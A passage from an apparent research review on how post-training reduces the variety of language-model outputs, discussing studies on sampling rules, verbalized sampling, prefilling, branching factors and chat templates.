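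The lost variety among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting raised the base model's score on school mathematics from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the RL-Zero mathematics model and Think with its reasoning switched off, which both scored about 49% on competition algebra. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 points for Think.

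### Longer answers that combine several base answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent loss to two harmless causes: alignment removes poor answers, and it combines the content of several base answers into one longer answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its Chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, sampling five answers to each.

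On controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often disagreed. The Chat model was much more likely to present both sides, and did so consistently. The vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, which suggests collapse by that measure alone, but the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412. Lake and colleagues describe the change as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers a range of reasonable views.

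Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the Chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated how much of the information in each base answer a Chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with much information that the Chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to contain little new information. They therefore found little sign that alignment suppresses useful information.

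The evidence comes from one small model. With only five samples per question at a low temperature of 0.5, rare but good base answers were unlikely to appear. The evidence also relies on GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. If GPT-4 undervalues unusual answers, their disappearance will look like the removal of bad answers.

The task-by-task split only partly reconciles the two papers. It confirms that removing errors accounts for some of the loss, but this is the smaller part on most of the checkable tasks. The split cannot be computed for the questions of opinion and advice that Lake and colleagues studied, because they have no answer key. Yet Think lost most on this kind of question. Its embedding distance fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. The split also does not test whether one aligned answer contains the content of several base answers.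 Testing that would require applying a content comparison like Lake and colleagues' to the PRISM answers.

Combining several views in one answer still changes what the output is useful for. A reader who wants an overview is better served by one balanced answer than by five one-sided ones, but someone simulating a population needs the one-sided answers. The explanation that answers combine several views hardly applies to fiction, because a single story cannot stand in for five different stories.

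Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model to imitate the Chat model. When given example answers and a summary of the target answer, the base model's closest attempt on the open-ended requests was almost as similar to a Chat answer as two Chat answers are to each other (0.33 against 0.34). This supports the view that alignment draws on behaviour the base model already had, but it does not test how much of that behaviour the Chat model kept.

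### The empty reasoning block

Karouzos and colleagues intervened on the aligned model itself by testing the Think models without their written reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply and report that this did not restore variety in any task.

Their description is nearly right for the average across the 15 tasks, where embedding distance rose from 0.117 to 0.142, closing about 12% of the gap to the base model. Embedding distance fell on HumanEval, but their detailed results for summaries show large increases. The table also shows how often a language model preferred the summary to a human-written reference.

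| Source of the texts | Distance: base / Think / Think without reasoning | Gap closed | Preferred to reference: base / Think / Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 / 0.161 / 0.323 | 84% | 26% / 38% / 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.279 / 0.091 / 0.220 | 69% | 48% / 98% / 50% |
| XSum news articles | 0.451 / 0.092 / 0.167 | 21% | 27% / 96% / 74% |

Quality fell as variety rose, so Think did not regain variety while keeping its usual quality. On the Reddit posts, its summaries were worse than the base model's, and most of their variety may come from failed summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Think without its reasoning roughly matched the base model in quality and came much closer to it in variety. Leaving the reasoning block empty may have revealed behaviour that survived from the base model, or it may have made Think perform badly in ways that happen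 to produce similar scores. Someone would have to read the summaries to tell which.

In either case, this one intervention cannot support Karouzos and colleagues' broader claim that inference-time methods alone are not enough. It is an unusual condition for a model that has learned to reason before answering, and they kept the aligned models at a temperature of 0.6 throughout. They also measured only final answers, as they acknowledge, so the reasoning behind those answers may have been more varied.

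### Stage-by-stage changes in fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked more closely at how post-training changes stories. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a public website, and cut each one off at several points. They then had the 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model and its versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR each write five continuations.

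The most direct measure of diversity collapse here is the variance in style among the five continuations of one opening. This variance was 83% of the base model's after SFT and about 40% after DPO and again after RLVR, so the biggest fall came at DPO. In Karouzos and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, however, most of the loss in diversity in fiction came at SFT. The two experiments differ in model size, task and whether they measure style or meaning, so a finding about which stage causes the collapse may not carry over to other settings.

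Li and colleagues also found that the aligned model's writing varied less within a story. They measured the distance in meaning from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A high ratio means that some sentences stay close in meaning to the previous one while others move far from it. For *New Yorker* stories, the ratio was 0.105 in the human text, 0.096 in the base model's and 0.081 after DPO and RLVR. The aligned model moved between topics about as fast as the human writers, but at a more even pace.

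Their results on emotion show why the base model is a questionable standard. A classifier labelled 20% of the human sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. For surprise and curiosity, the shares were 21% for humans, 33% for the base model and 13% for the final model. In both cases, post-training moved the share from above the human level to below it.

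Li and colleagues consider the objection that this is simply good editing. They reply that the final model's writing is more muted than human writing, and further from it than the base model's was. Their own figures do not support this, since the final model is closer than the base model to the human level on conflict and surprise, and about equally far from it on neutral sentences. In three other model families, post-training also brought the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity closer to the human level for *New Yorker* stories.

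Their case is stronger on style. On a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of texts, human writing from the three sources differed by up to 0.61, while the final model's continuations differed by at most 0.01. The model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one. Since it received a fixed instruction to continue the text, this result describes its default behaviour, and an explicit request for a style might bring back some of the differences.

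Some of the change between the base model and SFT may also come from the prompt format. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other three models received it inside a chat format with an instruction. This difference does not affect comparisons among those three.

### Originality and unpredictability

Whether lost variety matters depends on what people want from the answers. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model and two aligned versions write four-line poems about everyday subjects. Human judges compared the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A poem by the base model won for originality on each of four subjects, for overall preference on one, and for pleasantness on none.

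The experiment is small, with five poems per model on each subject, but if the three models were equally original, one of them would get all four wins only about once in 27 times. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was unrelated to originality (−0.08). Training on people's preferences could therefore remove original answers even if no judge objected to originality. This result also complicates the idea of quality control, because a filter based on preference would discard many of the base model's most original poems.

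Games that reward unpredictability leave less room to disagree about quality. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against an opponent that could see their probabilities and chose the best immediate reply. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In rock-paper-scissors, where a perfectly random player would score 0, the large base model scored −15 and the aligned versions between −21 and −50. In the hiding game, where perfect play would score about 71, the base model scored 51 and the aligned versions between −38 and 6. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

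Sharper probabilities explain only part of the problem. In the single-number task, West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller aligned models until their next-token uncertainty was at least as high as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the shifted probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

### Similar answers from different models

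Collapse within each model would matter less if different models settled on different answers, because users could then get variety by switching models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way in *Artificial Hivemind*, the paper that reported the river and weaver metaphors. They used 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, drew 50 answers to each request from every model, and measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings.

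Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in a product description. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so they do not show how similar independent answers to the same request should be. Human answers to the same requests would be a better baseline.

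The agreement between models suggests a shared cause, because if each model had collapsed onto an arbitrary good answer, different companies' models should have settled on different answers. One possible explanation from theory is that training exaggerates a base model's preferences, which would produce similar results from base models with similar pretraining data. Similar preference data, or training on one another's outputs, could do the same. Jiang and colleagues compared the models with each other but not with their base versions, so their results cannot separate these explanations or show how much of the similarity existed before post-training.

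They also collected ratings from 25 people for each answer or pair of answers. Language models and reward models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Automated ratings, including the GPT-4 ratings that Lake and colleagues used, are therefore weaker evidence that aligned models lose variety only because poor answers are removed.

### Why changed outputs do not show lost abilities

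Comparing outputs can show that an aligned model answers differently from its base model, but not that it can no longer produce the base model's answers, because samples can miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples.

The sampling settings can make such answers rarer still. Suppose an aligned model chooses between two one-token answers and gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. At the temperature of 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used, the less likely answer falls to about 0.05%. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, which would exclude the less likely answer completely. The model would then give the same answer in every sample. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, the other answer would appear about once in a hundred samples. A second model that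 gave this answer a probability of one in a billion would produce the same 16 answers as the first under the original settings. Telling the two models apart requires either seeing their probabilities or changing how they are sampled, prompted or trained.

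## Changing how the model is sampled and prompted

The easiest ways to look for missing variety leave the network unchanged. A user can change the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities, or change the prompt. If either change brings back varied answers of good quality, the variety was hidden.

### Rules for choosing tokens

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it cannot restore an order that training has changed, and it promotes bad tokens along with good ones. Many sampling programs therefore also discard tokens from the bottom of the ranking. Three rules are common:

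- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Each rule makes an assumption about where to draw the line between good and bad tokens. After "The capital of France is", only one or two continuations make sense, while after "Once upon a time there was a", hundreds do. Top-k with k = 50 lets in dozens of bad tokens in the first case and drops many good ones in the second. Top-p adapts to the context, but it assumes that good tokens always hold the same share of the total probability. Min-p assumes that the cutoff is always the same fraction of the top token's probability.

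Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied all such cutoff rules together, including ideal ones that may choose a different cutoff at every step. They identified two properties a model needs for a cutoff to work well. A model is order-calibrated if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it, so that all valid texts are equally likely. They tested 14 models and found that both properties often fail.

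### Good words far down the ranking

To label a token as valid or invalid, Banayeeanzade and colleagues force the model to write it, then let the model finish the text by always taking the most likely next token. Another language model grades the result for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the token counts as valid if the grades reach 9 out of 10.

In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had started a story with "In". Three continuations led to good stories: the year 2045, which ranked first, a fragment at rank 507 that completed "Inebriated", and "Darth" at rank 35,007. Rank 508 produced a stray Chinese word. Rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded", so any cutoff that keeps "Inebriated" also keeps that misspelling.

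The grader agreed with human annotators on 81% of texts. Labelling errors would make even a perfectly ordered ranking look mixed, so the measured amount of mixing may be too high, although examples like these show that some of it is real. Ten randomly sampled endings per token gave nearly the same results as the single most likely one.

Larger models ordered their tokens slightly better. But when Banayeeanzade and colleagues required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, the share of valid continuations that remained after the cutoff stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

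How much the model's ranking of tokens matters depends on the task. When the task is to name a random US state, the valid answers are known exactly, so no grader is needed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an ideal cutoff, which kept as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones at each step, without using information about which tokens were valid. It achieved perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked all the valid tokens first, and a high temperature could then even out their probabilities. The missing states were hidden, and a better-placed cutoff was enough to recover them. When the task was to list random digits with a limit on their sum, the same kind of cutoff fell short.

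### Too much probability on a few good words

The shape of the next-token distribution is a separate problem, which temperature handles badly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that probability typically drops steeply over the few most likely tokens and then levels off into a very long tail. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 1,000 rare tokens, of which 100 are valid. At T = 1, a valid alternative appears 0.1% of the time and an invalid token 0.9%. At T = 2, valid alternatives rise to 7.6%, but invalid tokens rise to 68%.

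In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried such settings on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the effective number of different answers with the Vendi score, counting only answers with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary ones. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 while keeping the ten most likely tokens increased the score from 2.41 to 3.28 on chat requests but lowered it from 5.25 to 3.07 on stories. Keeping twenty tokens instead of ten lowered the story score further, to 0.44.

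Neither calibration standard refers to the base model. A base model can also rank words badly or favour a few of them, so a post-trained model's failure on these tests does not show what post-training changed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues plot pretrained and post-trained models together, but they discuss only the effect of size and leave open the effect of each training stage.

Jang and colleagues report figures by stage for a related task. They asked the OLMo-2 models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, and measured the total variation distance between the requested and actual proportions. The average was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Additional training alone does not seem to cause the increase, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much additional pretraining but no instruction tuning, scored 0.17, against 0.20 for its base model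 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

### Small losses over a long text

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that losses multiply across the many choices in a text. Suppose a text has 50 points where any cutoff that keeps at least 99% of the retained tokens valid also discards at least a tenth of the valid continuations. If 95% of finished texts must be valid, the share of valid tokens can fall below 99% at no more than five of those points. At each of the other 45, the cutoff discards at least a tenth of the valid continuations. Since 0.9^45 is less than 0.01, fewer than one in a hundred valid texts can still be generated.

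They prove a similar result for the shape of the probability distribution. Even if a model ranked every valid token above every invalid one, with probabilities that fell by a constant factor from each rank to the next, temperature alone could not give both high validity and high diversity. As the required validity approaches 100%, each point where the text could branch roughly halves the upper limit on diversity. After ten such points, the effective number of texts is at most about a thousandth of the number of valid texts.

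The first theorem assumes that the program picks evenly among the tokens it keeps, but real programs use the model's probabilities, under which most tokens in the tail almost never appear. Sampling at T = 1 with no cutoff leaves every valid text reachable, and most of the output may still be valid, but many valid texts are too rare to turn up in any practical number of samples. An answer can therefore be in the distribution even though no cutoff rule makes it common without also letting in invalid texts.

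Such an answer may still be easy to reach by other means. In the example with 1,000 rare tokens, a program that could recognise and discard the bad results at T = 2 would find valid alternatives in 24% of the rest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried something similar by allowing only tokens labelled valid at the first two positions and sampling normally afterwards. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting that kept validity at 80% or more. The scores varied by about 0.15 either way, so the advantage over top-k is uncertain. Labelling every candidate token is also impractical for ordinary use. The theorems apply only to cutoff rules and temperature, not to changes in the prompt.

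### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* introduced a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. A typical version requests five responses drawn from the full distribution, or only from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The method is based on the paper's account of typicality bias. If post-training makes a model give the most typical response to any prompt, a request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical joke. A request for a distribution of jokes gets a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request. According to the paper, this set should resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

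The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt, generated in lists of five. These answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as far apart in meaning as answers from ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
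| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Almost all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, while most of the improvement for poems and stories came with the request for probabilities. Quality fell somewhat in smaller models and less in larger ones.

The most useful experiment for separating hidden from removed variety used Tülu 3, tested at successive stages of training. Tülu 3 is an open series from the Allen Institute for AI, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. Ordinary prompts gave 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling gave about 30% at every stage. The paper reports that verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity after DPO. That figure includes the diversity that ordinary prompts already produced, and the recovery fraction,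 which excludes it, is about 56%.

DPO seems to have hidden variety rather than removed it, since it halved the variety under ordinary prompts but hardly changed the variety under the new prompt. The drop from 45% to 30% was already there after SFT, and the new prompt did not reverse it. This matches the theoretical expectation that SFT is more likely to remove variety and reward training is more likely to hide it. But the base model's score includes whatever variety came from bad poems, so some of the missing 15 points may not be worth recovering. The new prompt may also limit the score itself. A base model cannot reliably follow that prompt, so no one knows what the score would be before any variety was lost.

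### Later tests of the method

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their training method with verbalized sampling. They had two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, write 30 long stories or book passages for each of 100 prompts on two benchmarks. With verbalized sampling, diversity was 1.4 to 1.9 times that of ordinary sampling, close to the original result, and judged quality rose in all four comparisons. The gain therefore also holds for small models and longer texts.

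It is less clear whether the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 93.8% of the possible answers when it gave probabilities and 92.4% when it did not. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without them. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists often did better than every published method they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the original paper's because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, while earlier work had collected roughly 8 to 32.

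Lists probably work because the model can see the answers it has already written and avoid repeating them. Jang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o fit this explanation. Eight prompts requested one answer per call, and each missed the stated proportions by an average of at least 0.43. One of them gave the model a sampling algorithm to follow, which did not help because the algorithm needed a random number and the model's random numbers were also skewed. When a single call requested a whole list of outcomes, the average error was 0.03. Asking for the probabilities directly did equally well.

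### Why larger models repeat themselves more

If post-training only hid variety, we might expect larger models to show more of it under a good prompt, since they contain more knowledge. Springer and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Each base model and its instruction-tuned version wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model described each story with one word for each of eight features, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the entropy of these words, averaged over the features.

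Variety rose with model size in the base models and fell in the instruction-tuned ones. Incoherent base stories alone probably do not explain the widening gap, because larger base models should write fewer of them. Part of the gap at any one size may come from the prompts, since the base models received the opening words to continue and the instruction-tuned models received an instruction.

Springer and colleagues also asked the tuned models to brainstorm before writing, or to write 2, 8 or 32 stories in one context with an instruction to vary them. Writing many stories together narrowed but did not close the gap. With this prompt, variety still fell as Qwen2.5 models got larger, but it stayed about level across Llama 3 sizes.

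This is compatible with *Verbalized Sampling*, which found that its prompt added 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity in larger models as in smaller ones. A larger model that starts with less diversity can gain more and still end up less varied. Springer and colleagues' models are also better suited to measuring the loss of diversity, since the researchers had the base version of each.

Their explanation is that larger models imitate the post-training data more closely. Among models they trained, those that predicted the post-training data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more post-training examples reduced variety further. In a controlled test, they trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories whose topics came from a list of 5, 14 or 48. After ordinary SFT, the variety of the model's stories followed the variety of the list. This result matches what the theory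 of SFT predicts and suggests that the loss of variety depends on the data as well as the method.

Springer and colleagues' remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates choosing content from writing it by adding content tags to the pretraining documents. During post-training, the model learns to write responses that fit the tags, but it isn't trained to predict the tags themselves. Given a request, the finished model first writes tags and then a response that fits them. It scored about as well as an ordinary SFT model on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

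| Diversity of stories (entropy) | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary model after SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Base model pretrained with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Tagged model after anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Anchored training closed 73% of the gap to the ordinary base model at 0.6 billion parameters, 56% at 1 billion and about 85% at 2.5 billion. The largest model lost nothing compared with its own base model, which scored 8.27.

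The last two rows come from the same weights. The 2.5-billion-parameter model's stories are nearly as uniform as an ordinary SFT model's when it answers directly, but as varied as its base model's when it writes tags first. So a model's direct answers can become uniform while its variety is fully preserved elsewhere in the network. However, this training was designed to preserve that variety, unlike ordinary post-training.

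Applying the method only in post-training left diversity close to that of ordinary SFT. Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot establish the effect. But in that test the model also trained on the tags of the post-training examples, so it learned their narrow range of content. The result does not rule out other ways of recovering variety from an ordinary model.

### Recovered behaviour or skill at making lists

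A varied list could come from the base model's distribution, which the prompt has uncovered. It could also come from post-training, if that made the model better at following instructions to name several different things. West and Potts saw aligned models avoid repeats in number sequences, and this habit would make any list look varied.

*Gacha Decoding* shows how much the second explanation can account for. The model names the decisions that will shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It lists options for each decision in turn, based on the choices so far, and a program picks one at random. The model then writes an answer that follows the plan. On chat requests, with 256 answers each from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the quality-controlled Vendi score was 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling. The score fell by half when the model picked from its own lists, because the model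 tended to pick options near the middle.

The method's output stayed varied even when the program always took the model's most likely token, so that the outside random choices were the only source of variation. Plain lists and verbalized sampling lost much of their variety under the same condition. Among Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, those better at following instructions produced more diverse output with this method but less diverse ordinary answers to chat requests. A model can thus supply varied content without having a varied distribution of answers. High diversity under a prompt shows that the model can still produce the alternatives, but not that it has kept the base model's tendency to vary among them.

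Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one survey answer per call instead of a list, but varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description. The distance from real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect on variety, so the model was not responding to just any change in the prompt. On two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution that the same model gave when asked to describe public opinion. Some variation in opinion was therefore easy to bring out by changing the prompt. However, the study compared the models' answers with people's answers and the models' own descriptions, not with a base model's answers.

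Prompts also seem to leave some variety unused. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of the base model's original layers back into a post-trained model and used the same verbalized sampling prompt with and without them. Restoring the layers made additional correct answers more likely to appear, so the prompt alone had not brought out all the variety the base model could offer. But because the restored layers came from the base model, the result doesn't show that the missing variety survived in the post-trained weights.

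Most of these experiments measure how much the answers vary, and both explanations predict an increase. The frequencies of particular answers would be more informative. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 25%, a weaver in 10% and a glacier in 5%, and its aligned version always chooses the river. If the aligned model is asked for a list of four metaphors and gives these four, each makes up a quarter of the answers. Diversity has then fully recovered, since the effective number of answers is 4, compared with the base model's 2.8. But the total variation distance from the base distribution has only fallen from 0.40 to 0.35.

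The stated probabilities could correct this if they matched the base model's. *Verbalized Sampling* offers some evidence that they do. It asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, and the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of pretraining text. But a model could estimate how often people mention each state without having kept any tendency to name them at that rate. A stronger test would take a model family with a public base version, collect several thousand base model answers to an open-ended prompt, remove the bad ones, and check whether the aligned model's prompted answers occur in similar proportions.

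To help settle where the variety comes from, researchers could pretrain a control model on text in which stories cover only five topics but other documents cover many more, then post-train it in the usual way. This model would have no wide distribution of stories to recover. If it still wrote stories as varied as an ordinary model's when asked for a list, general knowledge and list-making would be enough to explain the effect.

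## Prefilled text, chat templates and mixing in the base model

A language model bases each token on all the text before it, so changing the first word of an answer changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Researchers can therefore test for hidden variety by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the answer themselves and letting the model continue. They can also change the formatting around the prompt, or let the base model write some of the words.

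### The first token of an answer

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studied first tokens in mathematics, where answers usually open with a neutral word such as "First", "Let" or "To". On school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely opener an average probability of 65% and its 20th most likely about 1 in 77,000. When Kim and No forced the 20th opener and let the model finish as usual, it solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the most likely opener. With the first token excluded, answers that all began with the 20th opener still varied more than ordinary answers, and an even mix of the top 20 openers gave the most variety.

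Post-training may create much of this preference. The base version of Google's Gemma4-31B spread probability more widely over openers, and forcing it to use its 20th choice lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 55.3%. The instruction-tuned version gave its first choice a probability of 99.5% and its 20th about 1 in 3 million, but accuracy was nearly the same with either (96.7% and 96.6%). Ordinary sampling would need about nine million answers for a 95% chance of producing the 20th opener, while prefilling it takes one token. The solutions that follow this opener were therefore hidden rather than removed.

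These problems were easy for the tuned Gemma model, so the choice of opener could make little difference. On a harder set, forcing the 20th opener lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 31.0% to 25.4%. Kim and No did not compare the variety they uncovered with a base model's, so their results can't be used to calculate a recovery fraction. The empty reasoning block that Karouzos and colleagues inserted as a prefill restored little variety on most tasks.

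### The branching factor

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman measure how many ways forward a model has at each step. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

branching factor = exp(total entropy of the answer / number of tokens)

Suppose a model writes three-token answers, choosing evenly between two tokens at each step. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely answers, and the branching factor is the cube root of 8, which is 2. If the model instead chose evenly among eight first tokens, each with only one possible continuation, there would still be eight answers and a branching factor of 2. Because the branching factor is an average over the answer, it does not show where the choices occur. It also ignores meaning, so two synonyms that lead to the same story count as two choices.

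Yang, Li and Holtzman compared base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks including exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times as high as the aligned models'. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 in a base model to 1.2 in an aligned one. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion effective openings and the aligned model about six.

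The size of the gap depends on the setting. On science and mathematics exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.31 for the aligned version. The main comparison used a temperature of 1 and put the aligned models' prompts in their official chat format, so the format may account for some of the gap there.

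More than one training stage contributed to the fall. On stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

Yang, Li and Holtzman advise branching early to get varied answers. As evidence, they kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of a reasoning model's answers, sampled new continuations and found that accuracy dropped sharply. This result is hard to interpret because, if the model samples both parts in the usual way, the combined answers have the same distribution as ordinary answers and average accuracy should not change. Something else in the set-up must have caused the drop. Kim and No's results better support varying the start of an answer.

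### Assistant-style openings and unexpected text

Branching also declines as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. Yang, Li and Holtzman attribute this decline to models conditioning on their own text. They propose that alignment reduces branching further by steering the model towards stock phrases such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write.

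In one test, a small aligned model supplied words wherever the base version of Llama-3-70B was uncertain. The branching factor dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. Part of the drop may result from the design, because the aligned model took over where the base model had the most options. A useful control would insert words chosen with equal confidence but in a different style, such as the opening of a newspaper report. That would show whether assistant phrases in particular narrow what follows or whether any clear opening does.

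Even with that control, the experiment could not support their further inference that alignment does not fundamentally change the model. It tests only the direction from base to aligned, and it does not use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model whose variety is in question.

Another of their experiments does intervene on aligned models. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let it continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped and then fell as the model wrote more of its own text, but it stayed lower and fell faster in the aligned models. In a related test, a model partway through a planned task, such as guiding a robot through a warehouse, received a message that part of the plan had failed. This raised the branching factor more than a message reporting normal progress did, but the effect was smaller in heavily aligned models.

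An aligned model's low branching factor is therefore not fixed. But any model is likely to be uncertain after random tokens, even one that can no longer write varied stories. The experiment did not check whether the new continuations were good or resembled the base model's.

*Moir* (2026), a paper on editing what models know, reports that when OLMo-2-7B-Instruct received only the marker that begins a text, more than 52% of its outputs opened with the marker for an assistant's turn. When the model continued from a single random token, no first generated token appeared in more than 0.66% of outputs. However, a varied first token does not guarantee varied or sensible text.

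A stronger test would prefill a coherent but unusual opening, such as the first sentence of a published story, and compare the aligned model's continuations with the base model's at equal quality. Li and colleagues came close by having models continue human-written story openings, and the final aligned model still varied much less in style than the base model. However, they put the opening in the user's request instead of at the start of the model's answer, so the chat format may have kept the model in its usual style.

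### Chat templates

Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. Special tokens and role names mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Chat programs add this text automatically, so most users never see it.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the chat template. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. The increase was most consistent in story completion, where the average embedding distance between answers was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large without the template, depending on the model and the set of stories.

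They then tested which parts of the template reduce variety. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless imitations restored only a little variety. Removing them but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored more, and the bare request restored the most. The narrowing is therefore tied to the conversational format as well as to the special tokens. On stories, an explicit request for creativity did not make up for the template's effect. For a small Llama model completing stories from one collection, the embedding distance was 0.199 with the template, 0.226 with the template and a request for diversity, and 0.377 with the bare request.

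The template also affects how similar different models' outputs are. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote metaphors about time. With chat templates, most compared time to a river or a weaver, as in Jiang and colleagues' study. Without them, the comparisons included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

Removing the template changes a model's abilities as well as the variety of its output. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on templated conversations and tested its abilities with and without the template. The table shows the scores as percentages.

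| Task | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WSC273) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

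On every task except the last, removing the template moved the score most or all of the way back to the base model's, or past it. Scores fell in mathematics and instruction following, but rose in programming, factual questions and pronoun puzzles, where the base model had been better. The unfamiliar format could explain the falls, but not the gains. Much of the base model's behaviour seems to have survived the fine-tuning, with the template determining whether it appears. However, this model had been through SFT only, and the same may not hold after heavier post-training.

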